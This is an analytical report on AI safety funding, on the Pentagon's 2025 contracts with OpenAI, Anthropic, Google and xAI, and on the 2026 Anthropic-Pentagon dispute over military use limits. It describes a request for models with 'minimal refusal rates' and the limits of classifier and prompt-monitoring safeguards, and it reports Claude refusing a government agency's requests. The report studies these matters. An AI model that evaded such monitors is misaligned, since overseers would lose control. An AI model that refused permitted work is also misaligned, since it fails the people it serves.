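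Funding like this can support work that labs use but might not individually pay an outsider to do. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, an earlier grant supported SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which examines whether models could help someone do dangerous laboratory work with viruses.

The fund's independence from the labs is a harder question. Under the 2024 call, critical views of the funders would not rule out a proposal. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at that time. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. This removes a layer of separation between the labs and the researchers who test their models, though it doesn't show that the labs influence the choice of projects.

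In *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI caps its revenue from for-profit AI developers, or from charities acting on their behalf, at 10 per cent of its total revenue. In 2024 the cap would have allowed about $2.4 million. A grant from the AI Safety Fund would fall well under the cap even if FAR.AI counted all of it as money from the labs.

### What restricted grants cost the recipient

The funders' published terms show where the pressures come from, but not how much research a lab loses. The first pressure is on the choice of project. A team that wanted to study older or smaller models, for instance, had no reason to apply to the AI Safety Fund's cybersecurity call unless it changed its plan. Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) excludes research whose outcomes focus on advocating specific policies or legislation. That seems a reasonable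 limit for a science programme, but a lab that thinks its findings show that a new law is needed must use other money to argue for it.

Overheads are easier to put numbers on. These are costs such as accounting and management that don't belong to any one project. Several funders cap them at 10 per cent, some of the whole award and others of direct costs. Schmidt Sciences uses the whole award, so it allows $100,000 in an award of $1 million. Open Philanthropy's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities to 10 per cent of direct costs, which would be about $91,000 of the same award. Foresight Institute also uses direct research costs for its AI safety grants, and states in its *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) only that it "may" fund overheads.

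FAR.AI spent $7.52 million on its programmes in 2024 and $1.09 million on management, or 14 per cent of programme spending. If all its funding had come from grants that capped overhead at 10 per cent of direct costs, it would have been about $330,000 short. MIRI's management costs in 2025 were 36 per cent of its programme costs, so the same cap would have left it about $1.45 million short.

Some of the difference between MIRI and FAR.AI is only bookkeeping. MIRI puts almost all its rent under management, while FAR.AI, which runs a shared office as one of its programmes, puts almost all of its rent under programmes. Moving MIRI's rent to programmes would reduce its ratio to about 25 per cent. Labs can do something similar in grant budgets by charging more costs directly to the project, and Schmidt Sciences accepts allocated staff salaries. The caps may therefore hurt labs less than they appear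 to, though avoiding them this way takes more paperwork.

Short funding terms make it hard for labs to hire. Schmidt Sciences funds projects of about three years through one-year gifts, and later years are "not assured" because they depend on progress. A lab that promises a researcher a three-year job therefore risks having to pay for the last two years itself. The foundation will pay several years of a postdoctoral salary in advance where law or university rules require it, as in France. Foresight Institute typically avoids this problem by paying its whole grant at once, though it may split larger grants into instalments tied to milestones.

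FAR.AI says having many funders lets it offer long-term positions, but the published grant terms of two of its main funders, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund, run for one year at a time. At the end of 2024 it had $7.7 million in unrestricted net assets, enough for almost 11 months at that year's rate of spending. If spending doubled along with the research team, the money would last about five months. A gap between grants would then be a serious problem unless the restricted money happened to cover the salaries that needed paying.

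Delays add to this. Proposals for the AI Safety Fund's cybersecurity call were due on 20 January 2025, and the Forum announced the recipients on 11 December. Some may have received money earlier, but almost 11 months is a long time to keep a team available for a project that may last a year or less.

### A $10 million grant that adds $2 million

A lab can offset most of a large safety grant by cutting its own safety spending. Suppose a lab plans to spend $40 million of its own money on safety, then cuts this to $32 million after a donor gives it $10 million for safety research. Total safety spending rises by only $2 million, so the donor has paid five dollars for each extra dollar of safety work.

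Finding the missing $8 million would take records that a grant report normally leaves out:

- the safety budget that the lab approved before it knew about the grant
- its actual safety spending, divided by source of funds
- requests for safety staff or compute that managers withdrew after the grant arrived
- the budget lines that grew by $8 million in the same period

Even these might not prove substitution, because the lab could have been about to cut safety anyway.

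The effect of a restricted grant depends heavily on what else the recipient does. If FAR.AI had already planned the study that the AI Safety Fund paid for, the grant would have freed money for another safety project or for overheads. The grant would have added less to the study the fund chose, but safety research as a whole would have lost little. At a company that also builds frontier models, the freed $8 million could pay for capability research. Open Philanthropy would have faced this risk in 2017 if it had restricted its grant to safety, since OpenAI could have moved its own money out of safety. The restriction would have forced OpenAI to spend more on safety only if the grant was larger than what OpenAI would have spent on safety without it.

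### Restricted grants or general support

The best argument for restricting a grant is that it protects the donor if the recipient changes its plans. Between 2024 and 2025, for example, MIRI cut research spending from $3.2 million to $1.8 million and raised outreach spending from $1.8 million to $3.8 million, so research fell from 65 per cent of its programme spending to 32 per cent. A donor who had given general support because they liked MIRI's research would have ended up paying largely for outreach.

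Those who favor general support can cite the same figures. MIRI's leaders evidently decided that outreach had become the better use of money, and they could shift to it within a year because hardly any of their funds were tied to research projects. If donors had restricted most of its balance to specific purposes, MIRI would have had to finish work it no longer thought most valuable or ask each donor for permission to change plans. Which side is right depends on whether the donor or the lab is the better judge of what to do next, which can't be determined from the accounts.

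A donor can give the same organisation both general support and restricted grants. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $7.7 million in general support in 2020, and separately gave it $150,000 for an AI safety retraining programme. A restriction suits a small project with clear boundaries, where the donor can easily see whether the work happened.

For a safety-only nonprofit that the donor trusts, I think general support is better, because any money the lab moves will probably still go to safety and the lab avoids most of the drawbacks of a restricted grant. At a company that also develops frontier models, general support does little to protect safety work, and the company can easily offset an ordinary restriction by cutting its own safety spending. A donor there could instead set a minimum for that spending and pay each instalment only after seeing accounts that show the company has met it. Open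 Philanthropy could have attached a condition like this to the second and third payments of its grant to OpenAI, which ran for three years at $10 million a year.

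## The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four AI labs

In the summer of 2025, the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The labs agreed to build military tools and to supply staff time and advice, including the kind of risk assessment that their own safety frameworks depend on.

Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from more than 400 pages of contract documents, including the original agreements and later amendments. Many of the documents are heavily redacted. The Intercept, a news site, obtained them through a freedom of information lawsuit with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and described them in September 2026 in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

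### What the labs agreed to deliver

All four labs agreed to build prototype AI tools for the armed forces, for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) emphasised "agentic" workflows in its announcement, in which an AI system carries out a multi-step task with limited supervision. OpenAI (2025) gave milder examples for its own contract, such as improving health care for service members, making purchasing data easier to use and defending against cyberattacks.

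Much of the agreed work was to be done by the labs' staff rather than by software. According to The Intercept, all four agreements had an information-sharing provision. The labs would give the Pentagon access to their best models, comment on its AI strategy, and brief it on how current models perform and what later ones might do. In return, they could receive test datasets and briefings on military missions and threats. Engineers and policy experts from each lab would join tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations, and the labs would also run "risk forecasting" exercises about the dangers of future models.

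Some of the work differed by company. Anthropic said it would build prototypes by fine-tuning an existing model (training it further) on the Pentagon's own data, and would help defence experts anticipate hostile uses of AI. Google agreed to lead seminars on "responsible AI" and to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use the technology. It could also supply its own AI chips and cloud infrastructure, according to *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025). Less is public about xAI's part. Fortune (2025) reported that the company said at the time it would build custom models for national security customers to use in classified settings.

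OpenAI's obligations grew in February 2026, when it agreed to put its models on classified networks. Under an amendment dated 27 February, it will also place engineers inside the military, possibly with combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations.

The government redacted descriptions of the deliverables it added in later versions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also redacted an entire "System Oversight" section in OpenAI's February amendment. The Google and xAI documents have no such section, but the government has yet to release those companies' agreements for classified networks, which may contain one. The Intercept reports no figures for the staff, hours or chips that any lab assigned to the work.

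### Why "other transaction" agreements leave a thin trail

The Pentagon made these deals as prototype "other transaction" agreements. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes these as a flexible but legally binding way to fund research and prototypes without all the regulations that apply to traditional contracts. Those regulations are mainly in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook on how agencies choose suppliers and what costs suppliers may charge. The agreements fall outside it, but the Pentagon still held a competition, and federal records list all four awards as competed.

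The cost rules matter more for tracing staff and compute. Under the federal cost accounting standards, a contractor must measure its costs consistently and assign them to particular contracts. If an engineer splits her week between a government project and other work, her employer must be able to justify how it divides her salary. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal record for OpenAI's agreement, lists the agreement as exempt from these standards, and the site's records for the other three labs list theirs as exempt too.

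The agreements are also for fixed amounts. Under such terms, the Pentagon generally pays an agreed sum for agreed work, whatever the work costs the lab, so it has little reason to ask for timesheets. The federal records also list no outside contribution to the projects. If a lab spends $5 million on a prototype and the Pentagon pays $2 million for it, the $3 million the lab covers itself need not be disclosed publicly.

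An ordinary fixed-price purchase of commercial software can also be exempt from the cost accounting standards, so the type of agreement is only partly to blame. The labs may keep detailed records for their own management, and the redacted pages could include reporting requirements. But an investigator can't assume that a federal auditor has a list of who worked on the contract and for how long.

### Ceiling and commitment

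The Pentagon initially committed about 1 per cent of each contract's ceiling, the most it can pay under that contract. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists agreements with Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC, each with a value of $200,000,000, of which the department was obligating, or legally committing, $1,999,998. AIQ Phase is evidently xAI's contracting company, since the Pentagon announced awards to four labs that day and the other three contracted under recognisable names. OpenAI had received its award a month earlier, on the same terms.

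The figures below also draw on HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* for Anthropic, HigherGov's *HQ08832590013* for Google and HigherGov's *HQ08832590015* for AIQ Phase.

| Lab | Ceiling | Committed | Record last modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $200 million | $1,999,999 | 31 March 2026 |
| Anthropic | $200 million | $1,999,998 | 15 August 2025 |
| Google | $200 million | $1,999,998 | 15 August 2025 |
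| xAI (AIQ Phase) | $200 million | $1,999,998 | 15 August 2025 |

OpenAI's record is the most useful because the government modified it a month after the classified-network amendment. By then the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and had committed one extra dollar. Perhaps the amendment brought no new money, or the Pentagon is paying for the classified work through another agreement or in a way that doesn't appear in public databases. The other three records are too old to rule out later commitments. None of the four shows what the Pentagon has paid.

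At least one other military agreement has committed more money to OpenAI. In October 2025, US Cyber Command committed $3.5 million to the company for "AI platform training", according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. That is $1.5 million more than the recorded commitment under the better-known $200 million deal.

Even the full ceiling would be small for a leading lab. Spread evenly over two years, it would come to $100 million a year. Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, which describes a leaked share prospectus. The $100 million would be about 2 per cent of Anthropic's revenue and 0.8 per cent of its operating expenses. The $2 million that the Pentagon committed at the start would have covered those expenses for less than an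 hour and a half.

Given these proportions, a lab is unlikely to rewrite its safety plan just for the revenue from this contract. Anthropic's two largest customers brought in more than $500 million each on average in 2025, at least five times what the Pentagon could pay in a year. A lab might still value the contract as a way into a much larger defence market. A government can also put pressure on a supplier in ways that a commercial customer can't, as Anthropic found in 2026.

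### How a small contract can use up scarce staff

A contract's share of a lab's budget is a poor guide to how much of any one specialist group's time it takes. Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees, of whom ten can test a model for dangerous capabilities and also hold the security clearances needed for classified work. If a military contract takes half the time of four of those ten, it uses 0.1 per cent of the lab's total staff time but 20 per cent of the group's. The lab can't quickly replace them, because few people have the skills and the government has to vet each newcomer.

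In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI promises that cleared engineers will help the government with the classified deployment and that "cleared safety and alignment researchers" will be "in the loop". It does not say how many researchers will be involved or how much of their time this will take. The risk forecasting in all four agreements probably requires similar staff, since a lab needs the same expertise to decide which dangers its safety framework should cover and predict when a new model might pose them.

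The contract would displace other safety work only if these researchers had such work planned and nobody else took it over. A lab could instead hire more people, but the number it could fund from the contract depends on how much of the ceiling is paid. If a specialist costs $500,000 a year (an illustrative figure), the ceiling of $100 million a year would pay for 200, while the $2 million committed at the start, spread over two years, would pay for two. A lab that assigned ten people to the contract with only the initial commitment would have to fund the other eight itself.

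A lab's staff can also keep working for a funder that pays almost nothing. During its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models "at nominal cost", with continuing support from its engineers, while the military moved to other suppliers. Its engineers could have been as busy as before, but the spending records would have shown almost none of that work.

How much computing capacity the contracts use up is harder to judge. Fine-tuning a model usually takes far less computing than training it, so a few prototypes would probably use little of a large lab's capacity. Heavy daily use across the armed forces could take considerably more, but a lab would normally charge for that and could buy extra capacity with the proceeds.

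### Safety work under the contracts

Some of the work the Pentagon bought could improve safety. The risk forecasts were supposed to help the Pentagon avoid surprises from new models and reduce the dangers they pose. The tabletop exercises and Google's seminars could serve a similar purpose. But a lab that already forecasts risks for its own safety framework could give the Pentagon much the same analysis, in which case the contract would pay for a briefing rather than new research.

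Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, doubts the value of the forecasts. She told The Intercept that the labs had offered little evidence in past forecasts and tended to emphasise speculative risks that suited them. She also sees a conflict of interest in relying on companies to report the risks of their own products, and would prefer independent assessments.

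The Pentagon was vague about how it tested the models before choosing them. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, a defence official said the department would assess the models' risks "as part of" the prototyping, but declined to elaborate. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the official should simply have said that the department would work with the labs on testing. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it carries out rigorous safety testing and does not share its model weights. Without the weights, the government can do less testing of its own.

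One item in OpenAI's contract papers requires "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that one version describes "mission models" as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". Though the item resembles safety work, the tests might therefore have been partly about making the model refuse less often. Khlaaf took "minimal refusal rates" to mean few or no safeguards. It could also have meant fewer mistaken refusals of routine military requests, since commercial models tend to decline many questions about weapons and targets.

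OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed this wording in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it and that the signed contract does not include it. The Pentagon says the phrase is in none of its active contracts with the company. There is some reason to doubt these accounts, because The Intercept had asked only for final documents and none of those it received was labeled a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours and later said the document was not final. On 6 February 2026, OpenAI and the government had also signed a paper accepting an expanded version with the same version number.

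By OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon asked for weaker safeguards, but whether OpenAI ever agreed is still disputed. The amendment of 27 February has the same heading about testing mission models, but the government redacted everything under it, so outsiders can't tell whether that work makes the models safer, more obedient or both.

OpenAI says it kept full control of its "safety stack", the technical safeguards around a model, when it agreed to the classified deployment. It will run the models only in the cloud and use classifiers, separate programs that check for prohibited uses. The company had stayed out of classified work before because it did not think its safeguards were ready. If that is right, the prospect of this contract led it to build protections that it would otherwise have built later or not at all. OpenAI has not published what they cost or whether the Pentagon paid for them.

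Anthropic had built its classified product before its July 2025 contract. According to R&D World, it partnered with Palantir, a defence software company, and Amazon Web Services in November 2024, and introduced its Claude Gov models in June 2025. The contract therefore can't have paid for the original safeguards, though it may have paid to maintain or improve them. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by thezvi, reports that Claude Gov could refuse requests, classifiers monitored its use, and Anthropic's engineers helped oversee it. Some of his sources are private, so this is difficult to check.

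OpenAI has claimed that other labs reduced or removed their safeguards for national security work and relied mainly on written usage policies. Anthropic's 2026 lawsuit against the government partly supports the first half of this claim. According to Sriram, Anthropic alleged in the suit that it had loosened many of its standard restrictions for such work. A model can have fewer restrictions than the public version and still refuse some requests, so thezvi's description could also be right.

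### Earlier changes to military-use policies

OpenAI and Google had both relaxed their rules on military work before they won these contracts. In January 2024, OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted broad principles that were easy to apply, and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as its existing cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

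In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to pursue certain kinds of surveillance or technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, defended the change by saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to work together on AI that, among other things, supported national security.

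Google still states some limits. In April 2026 a spokesperson told Axios that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". The weapons limit is narrower than Google's old pledge, which also covered weapons with a human operator.

The order of events is compatible with a change of terms in both cases, but it fits OpenAI better. OpenAI changed its policy about 17 months before its Pentagon award, and it could hardly have agreed to build prototypes for "warfighting" under a policy that banned warfare. Google's change came only five months before its award, but its old pledge had not kept it out of defence work. Kelly lists the Navy, the Air Force and the Defense Innovation Unit among Google's existing customers. Google could probably have done the logistics and office work in the 2025 agreement under its old pledge, though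 some intelligence or combat uses might have broken it.

The Pentagon is not known to have asked either company to change its policy, and the 2025 contracts were not yet on offer when OpenAI changed its own. It seems more likely that both companies wanted to be free to do defence business in general. OpenAI came close to saying so when it cited the DARPA project, which suggests it was partly adjusting its rules to fit work it was already doing for a military funder.

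Anthropic's loosening of its restrictions is better evidence of a change of terms, because the company says it made the changes to accommodate national security work. However, it had a reason to stress its flexibility, since it was suing a government that had accused it of being too restrictive. Claude Gov also predates the July 2025 agreement, so these exceptions show the influence of military customers as a group rather than of that contract.

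## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over use limits

In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which covered mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the government responded by trying to cut Anthropic off from all federal and defence business. This is the clearest known case of a funder asking a lab to abandon a stated commitment, and it is unusually well documented because Anthropic sued and the two sides' emails became evidence.

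Much of the detail comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She ruled for Anthropic, but the government did not dispute most of the facts she relied on.

### From the demand to the ban

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was already looser than its public one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

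In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic that it must remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services, so the demand applied to other AI companies too.

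Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording from early December to early March. According to thezvi, whose account relies partly on private sources, the Pentagon offered to keep the ability to override or disable an AI system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought those two words would let the Pentagon decide that no override was appropriate. Thezvi believes that the two sides probably agreed on weapons wording eventually, and that the last obstacle was the Pentagon's wish to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans.

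Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too risky to use and the second that the military can't do without it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

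At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He made the designation formal on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

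### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The Pentagon's main argument is about democratic authority. Voters elect the president, who appoints the people who run the military, and Congress and the courts limit what they may do. A company that sets limits through its terms of service has no such mandate. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander could reasonably object to needing a supplier's permission during an operation.

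Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions. It objected to lethal autonomous warfare partly because it believed its own product could not yet carry it out reliably. It also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was "not written to address". If that is right, a promise to stay within the law does not rule out much, because some forms of mass surveillance may be legal only because Congress never considered them.

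The dispute is also about whether a supplier may attach conditions to its sales to the military. The Pentagon can buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Lin made a similar point in March, writing that the department "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

Michael has argued that switching doesn't solve the problem, because defence contractors use Claude too. "Who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" he asked on CNBC in November, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also complained that day that Anthropic bars weapons development and battlefield management, restrictions that go well beyond the two limits at issue in February. He may have been referring to newer rules, which NDTV's *AI Models Now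 Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports Anthropic announced on 8 October, against using Claude to build targeting or fire-control software or to weaponise drones.

### Why two courts reached opposite results

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August, permanently blocking the designation before her. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. She found that once Claude is running on a Pentagon system, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users type. She concluded that the government had punished the company for publicly criticising it, which violated the First Amendment.

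The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers manipulation by "any person". The majority held that the government did not have to show hostile intent. In its view, the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company does nothing to the model after delivery.

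Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists some of the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one government agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA also required malicious intent.

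Some of this evidence looks weaker in the California court's order. The refusals Lin describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. She also describes an Anthropic executive questioning the use of Claude in an operation, which may be the episode the D.C. Circuit was referring to. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

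The courts also disagree about what Anthropic was punished for, which matters more here than the difference between the statutes. The D.C. Circuit held that the designation followed from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy. Lin thought the refusal alone would not have led to the ban. The limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude, and nobody there had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press.

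Hegseth's ultimatum fits the D.C. Circuit's explanation better because he tied the threat to the contract term. But the scale of the punishment fits Lin's explanation, since the department did not need to stop its contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work if it only wanted a supplier that set no limits on use.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major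 cases since 2018.

In the meantime, the upheld designation remains in force. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was ready to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October. Michael said in November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

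### OpenAI's agreement and the deals that followed

OpenAI began talking to the Pentagon about a replacement while Anthropic was still negotiating. Sam Altman contacted Michael one day after Hegseth's ultimatum, and the two had a framework within 24 hours, according to New York Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*. OpenAI accepted "all lawful use", the wording Anthropic had been trying to avoid.

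Some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the deal, and some ChatGPT users cancelled their accounts. Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the announcement, and he soon published new clauses under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon agreed that this rules out deliberately tracking Americans with personal data bought from companies. It also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate contract.

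If thezvi is right about the earlier talks, the clause on bought data is surprising, because the Pentagon conceded to OpenAI much of what it had just refused Anthropic. But the wording leaves the Pentagon some room. Because the clause uses the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", it may not cover information about Americans that the military picks up while watching someone else. It also opens by tying the limit to existing laws.

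In July, OpenAI said its contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance, no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons and no "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As described, these terms cover both limits that Anthropic lost its contract over. Altman said that Anthropic should get the same terms as OpenAI and should not be designated a risk.

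The Pentagon made agreements with other AI firms in May 2026. Hegseth's January order suggests that these include the "any lawful use" provision, unless his officials granted exceptions. This is hard to check because Google's and xAI's agreements for classified networks were still unpublished in September.

### What each limit depends on

A limit on military use can rest on a contract, existing law or technical safeguards that stop the model from doing certain things. Anthropic relied mainly on its contract, while OpenAI says it relies on a mixture.

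| Terms | Contract text | Existing law | Technical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two limits | Usage policy bans both uses | Anthropic considers the law on surveillance inadequate | Claude may refuse some requests, but Anthropic can't block or monitor use |
| OpenAI, first terms | Allows all lawful use | The main limit | Cloud-only deployment and classifiers run by OpenAI |
| OpenAI, surveillance clause | Bans intentional domestic surveillance, including with bought data | Clause cites the Fourth Amendment and surveillance laws | As above |
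| OpenAI, autonomous weapons | Bans directing such weapons, by OpenAI's account | Also applies | As above |

Anthropic had little technical control over how the Pentagon used Claude. The government version had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but the California court found that the monitor could not intervene and that Anthropic could not see the scores. Anthropic might therefore never have found out if the Pentagon had broken either limit. thezvi described much stronger, active monitoring, but the court's account is more reliable because it is based on evidence that the government did not dispute.

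The contract wording still mattered, partly because it affected which safeguards a lab could build. According to thezvi, both sides believed that under an "all lawful use" contract it would be illegal to design safeguards that blocked lawful requests. OpenAI accepted that phrase but says it kept full control of its safeguards. This leaves open whether its classifiers may block a lawful request. The answer may be in the "System Oversight" section that the government redacted from its February amendment.

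### What refusal cost Anthropic

The contract, worth up to $200 million, was a small part of Anthropic's possible loss. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) reports that, according to the company's share prospectus, contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue. That would be under $46 million a year, based on 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion.

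Anthropic expected to lose far more revenue from its other customers than from the Pentagon contract itself. In a declaration to the California court, it estimated that the full set of measures would cut revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the contract's ceiling. More than 100 business customers contacted the company about the ban, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

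The actual loss is probably smaller than this forecast, which assumed that Anthropic could do no business with federal agencies or defence contractors. Lin's injunction blocked that broader ban within a month, and the surviving designation covers only Pentagon contracts. Anthropic does say that its exclusion has cost it billions in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has tested the figure.

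The prospectus also warns of "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and of customers who might delay purchases, decide not to buy or ask for extra contractual protection, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Companies have a legal incentive to list every possible risk in a prospectus, so these warnings don't measure the actual harm either. Some of the effects were favorable. Claude reached first place in Apple's App Store after the OpenAI deal, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, so investors evidently did not think the dispute had ruined the business.

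Most of the cost came from the government's power over Anthropic's other customers. A foundation or corporate customer that disliked a lab's terms could withdraw its own money, but it couldn't order thousands of other companies to stop buying from the lab.

### Did the dispute lead Anthropic to drop its pause pledge?

On 24 February, the day Hegseth set his deadline, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. It dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The timing suggests that Anthropic may have weakened its safety framework under pressure from the Pentagon, but does not prove it.

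Anthropic cited competition as its reason. Semafor reported in February that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The usual argument for such a change is that if a lab stops alone with rivals close behind, it loses its position and the rivals build the same technology anyway.

The timing is the main evidence for a link with the contract. The ultimatum could hardly have caused a comprehensive rewrite that took effect the same day, but the Pentagon had made its demand several months earlier. Some of the competition could also have been for military customers. Hegseth told Amodei at their meeting that he had many other vendors to choose from.

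The evidence against a link is stronger. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it could use Claude, and a pledge about when to stop developing new models did not restrict that use. In the California court's account of the negotiations, the disputed terms are the two use limits, and the pause pledge does not come up. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's demand for fewer limits two days after the new policy took effect. If Anthropic had been rewriting its safety plan to please the Pentagon, it would presumably have started with the change the Pentagon had asked for.

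The two decisions make more sense given how much business each put at risk. A long pause could have threatened Anthropic's whole business, whereas government agencies provided less than 1 per cent of its revenue. The company may therefore have found it much easier to hold firm on use limits, even though rivals were just as ready to take its place. This is an inference, and it could be overturned by internal drafts of the policy, or by the emails between Amodei and Michael if they mention the pause pledge. The emails fill fewer than 50 pages of the court record and could be checked quickly.

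Anthropic can still choose to slow down without the pledge. According to Dima's *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (2026), Amodei announced in late November that each new model would get six extra weeks of work on its values before large-scale training. The measure runs until January, when the company will decide whether to extend it. That gives outsiders much less to rely on than a standing promise to pause.

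### Which terms changed

Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions the Pentagon wanted removed, though it is known for refusing. Late in the talks, according to thezvi, it became willing to allow some surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. This was at least an offer to change terms to keep a funder, though the two sides never signed the new contract. There is no full public list of the limits Anthropic was ready to give up, so it is hard to tell how much protection those limits provided.

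OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's wording, then soon got the Pentagon to accept tighter wording after OpenAI's staff and users objected. A lab depends on its employees and customers as well as its funders, which gave OpenAI's staff and users some power to push back. They could do so only because they knew about the deal, and they would not know about most contract negotiations.

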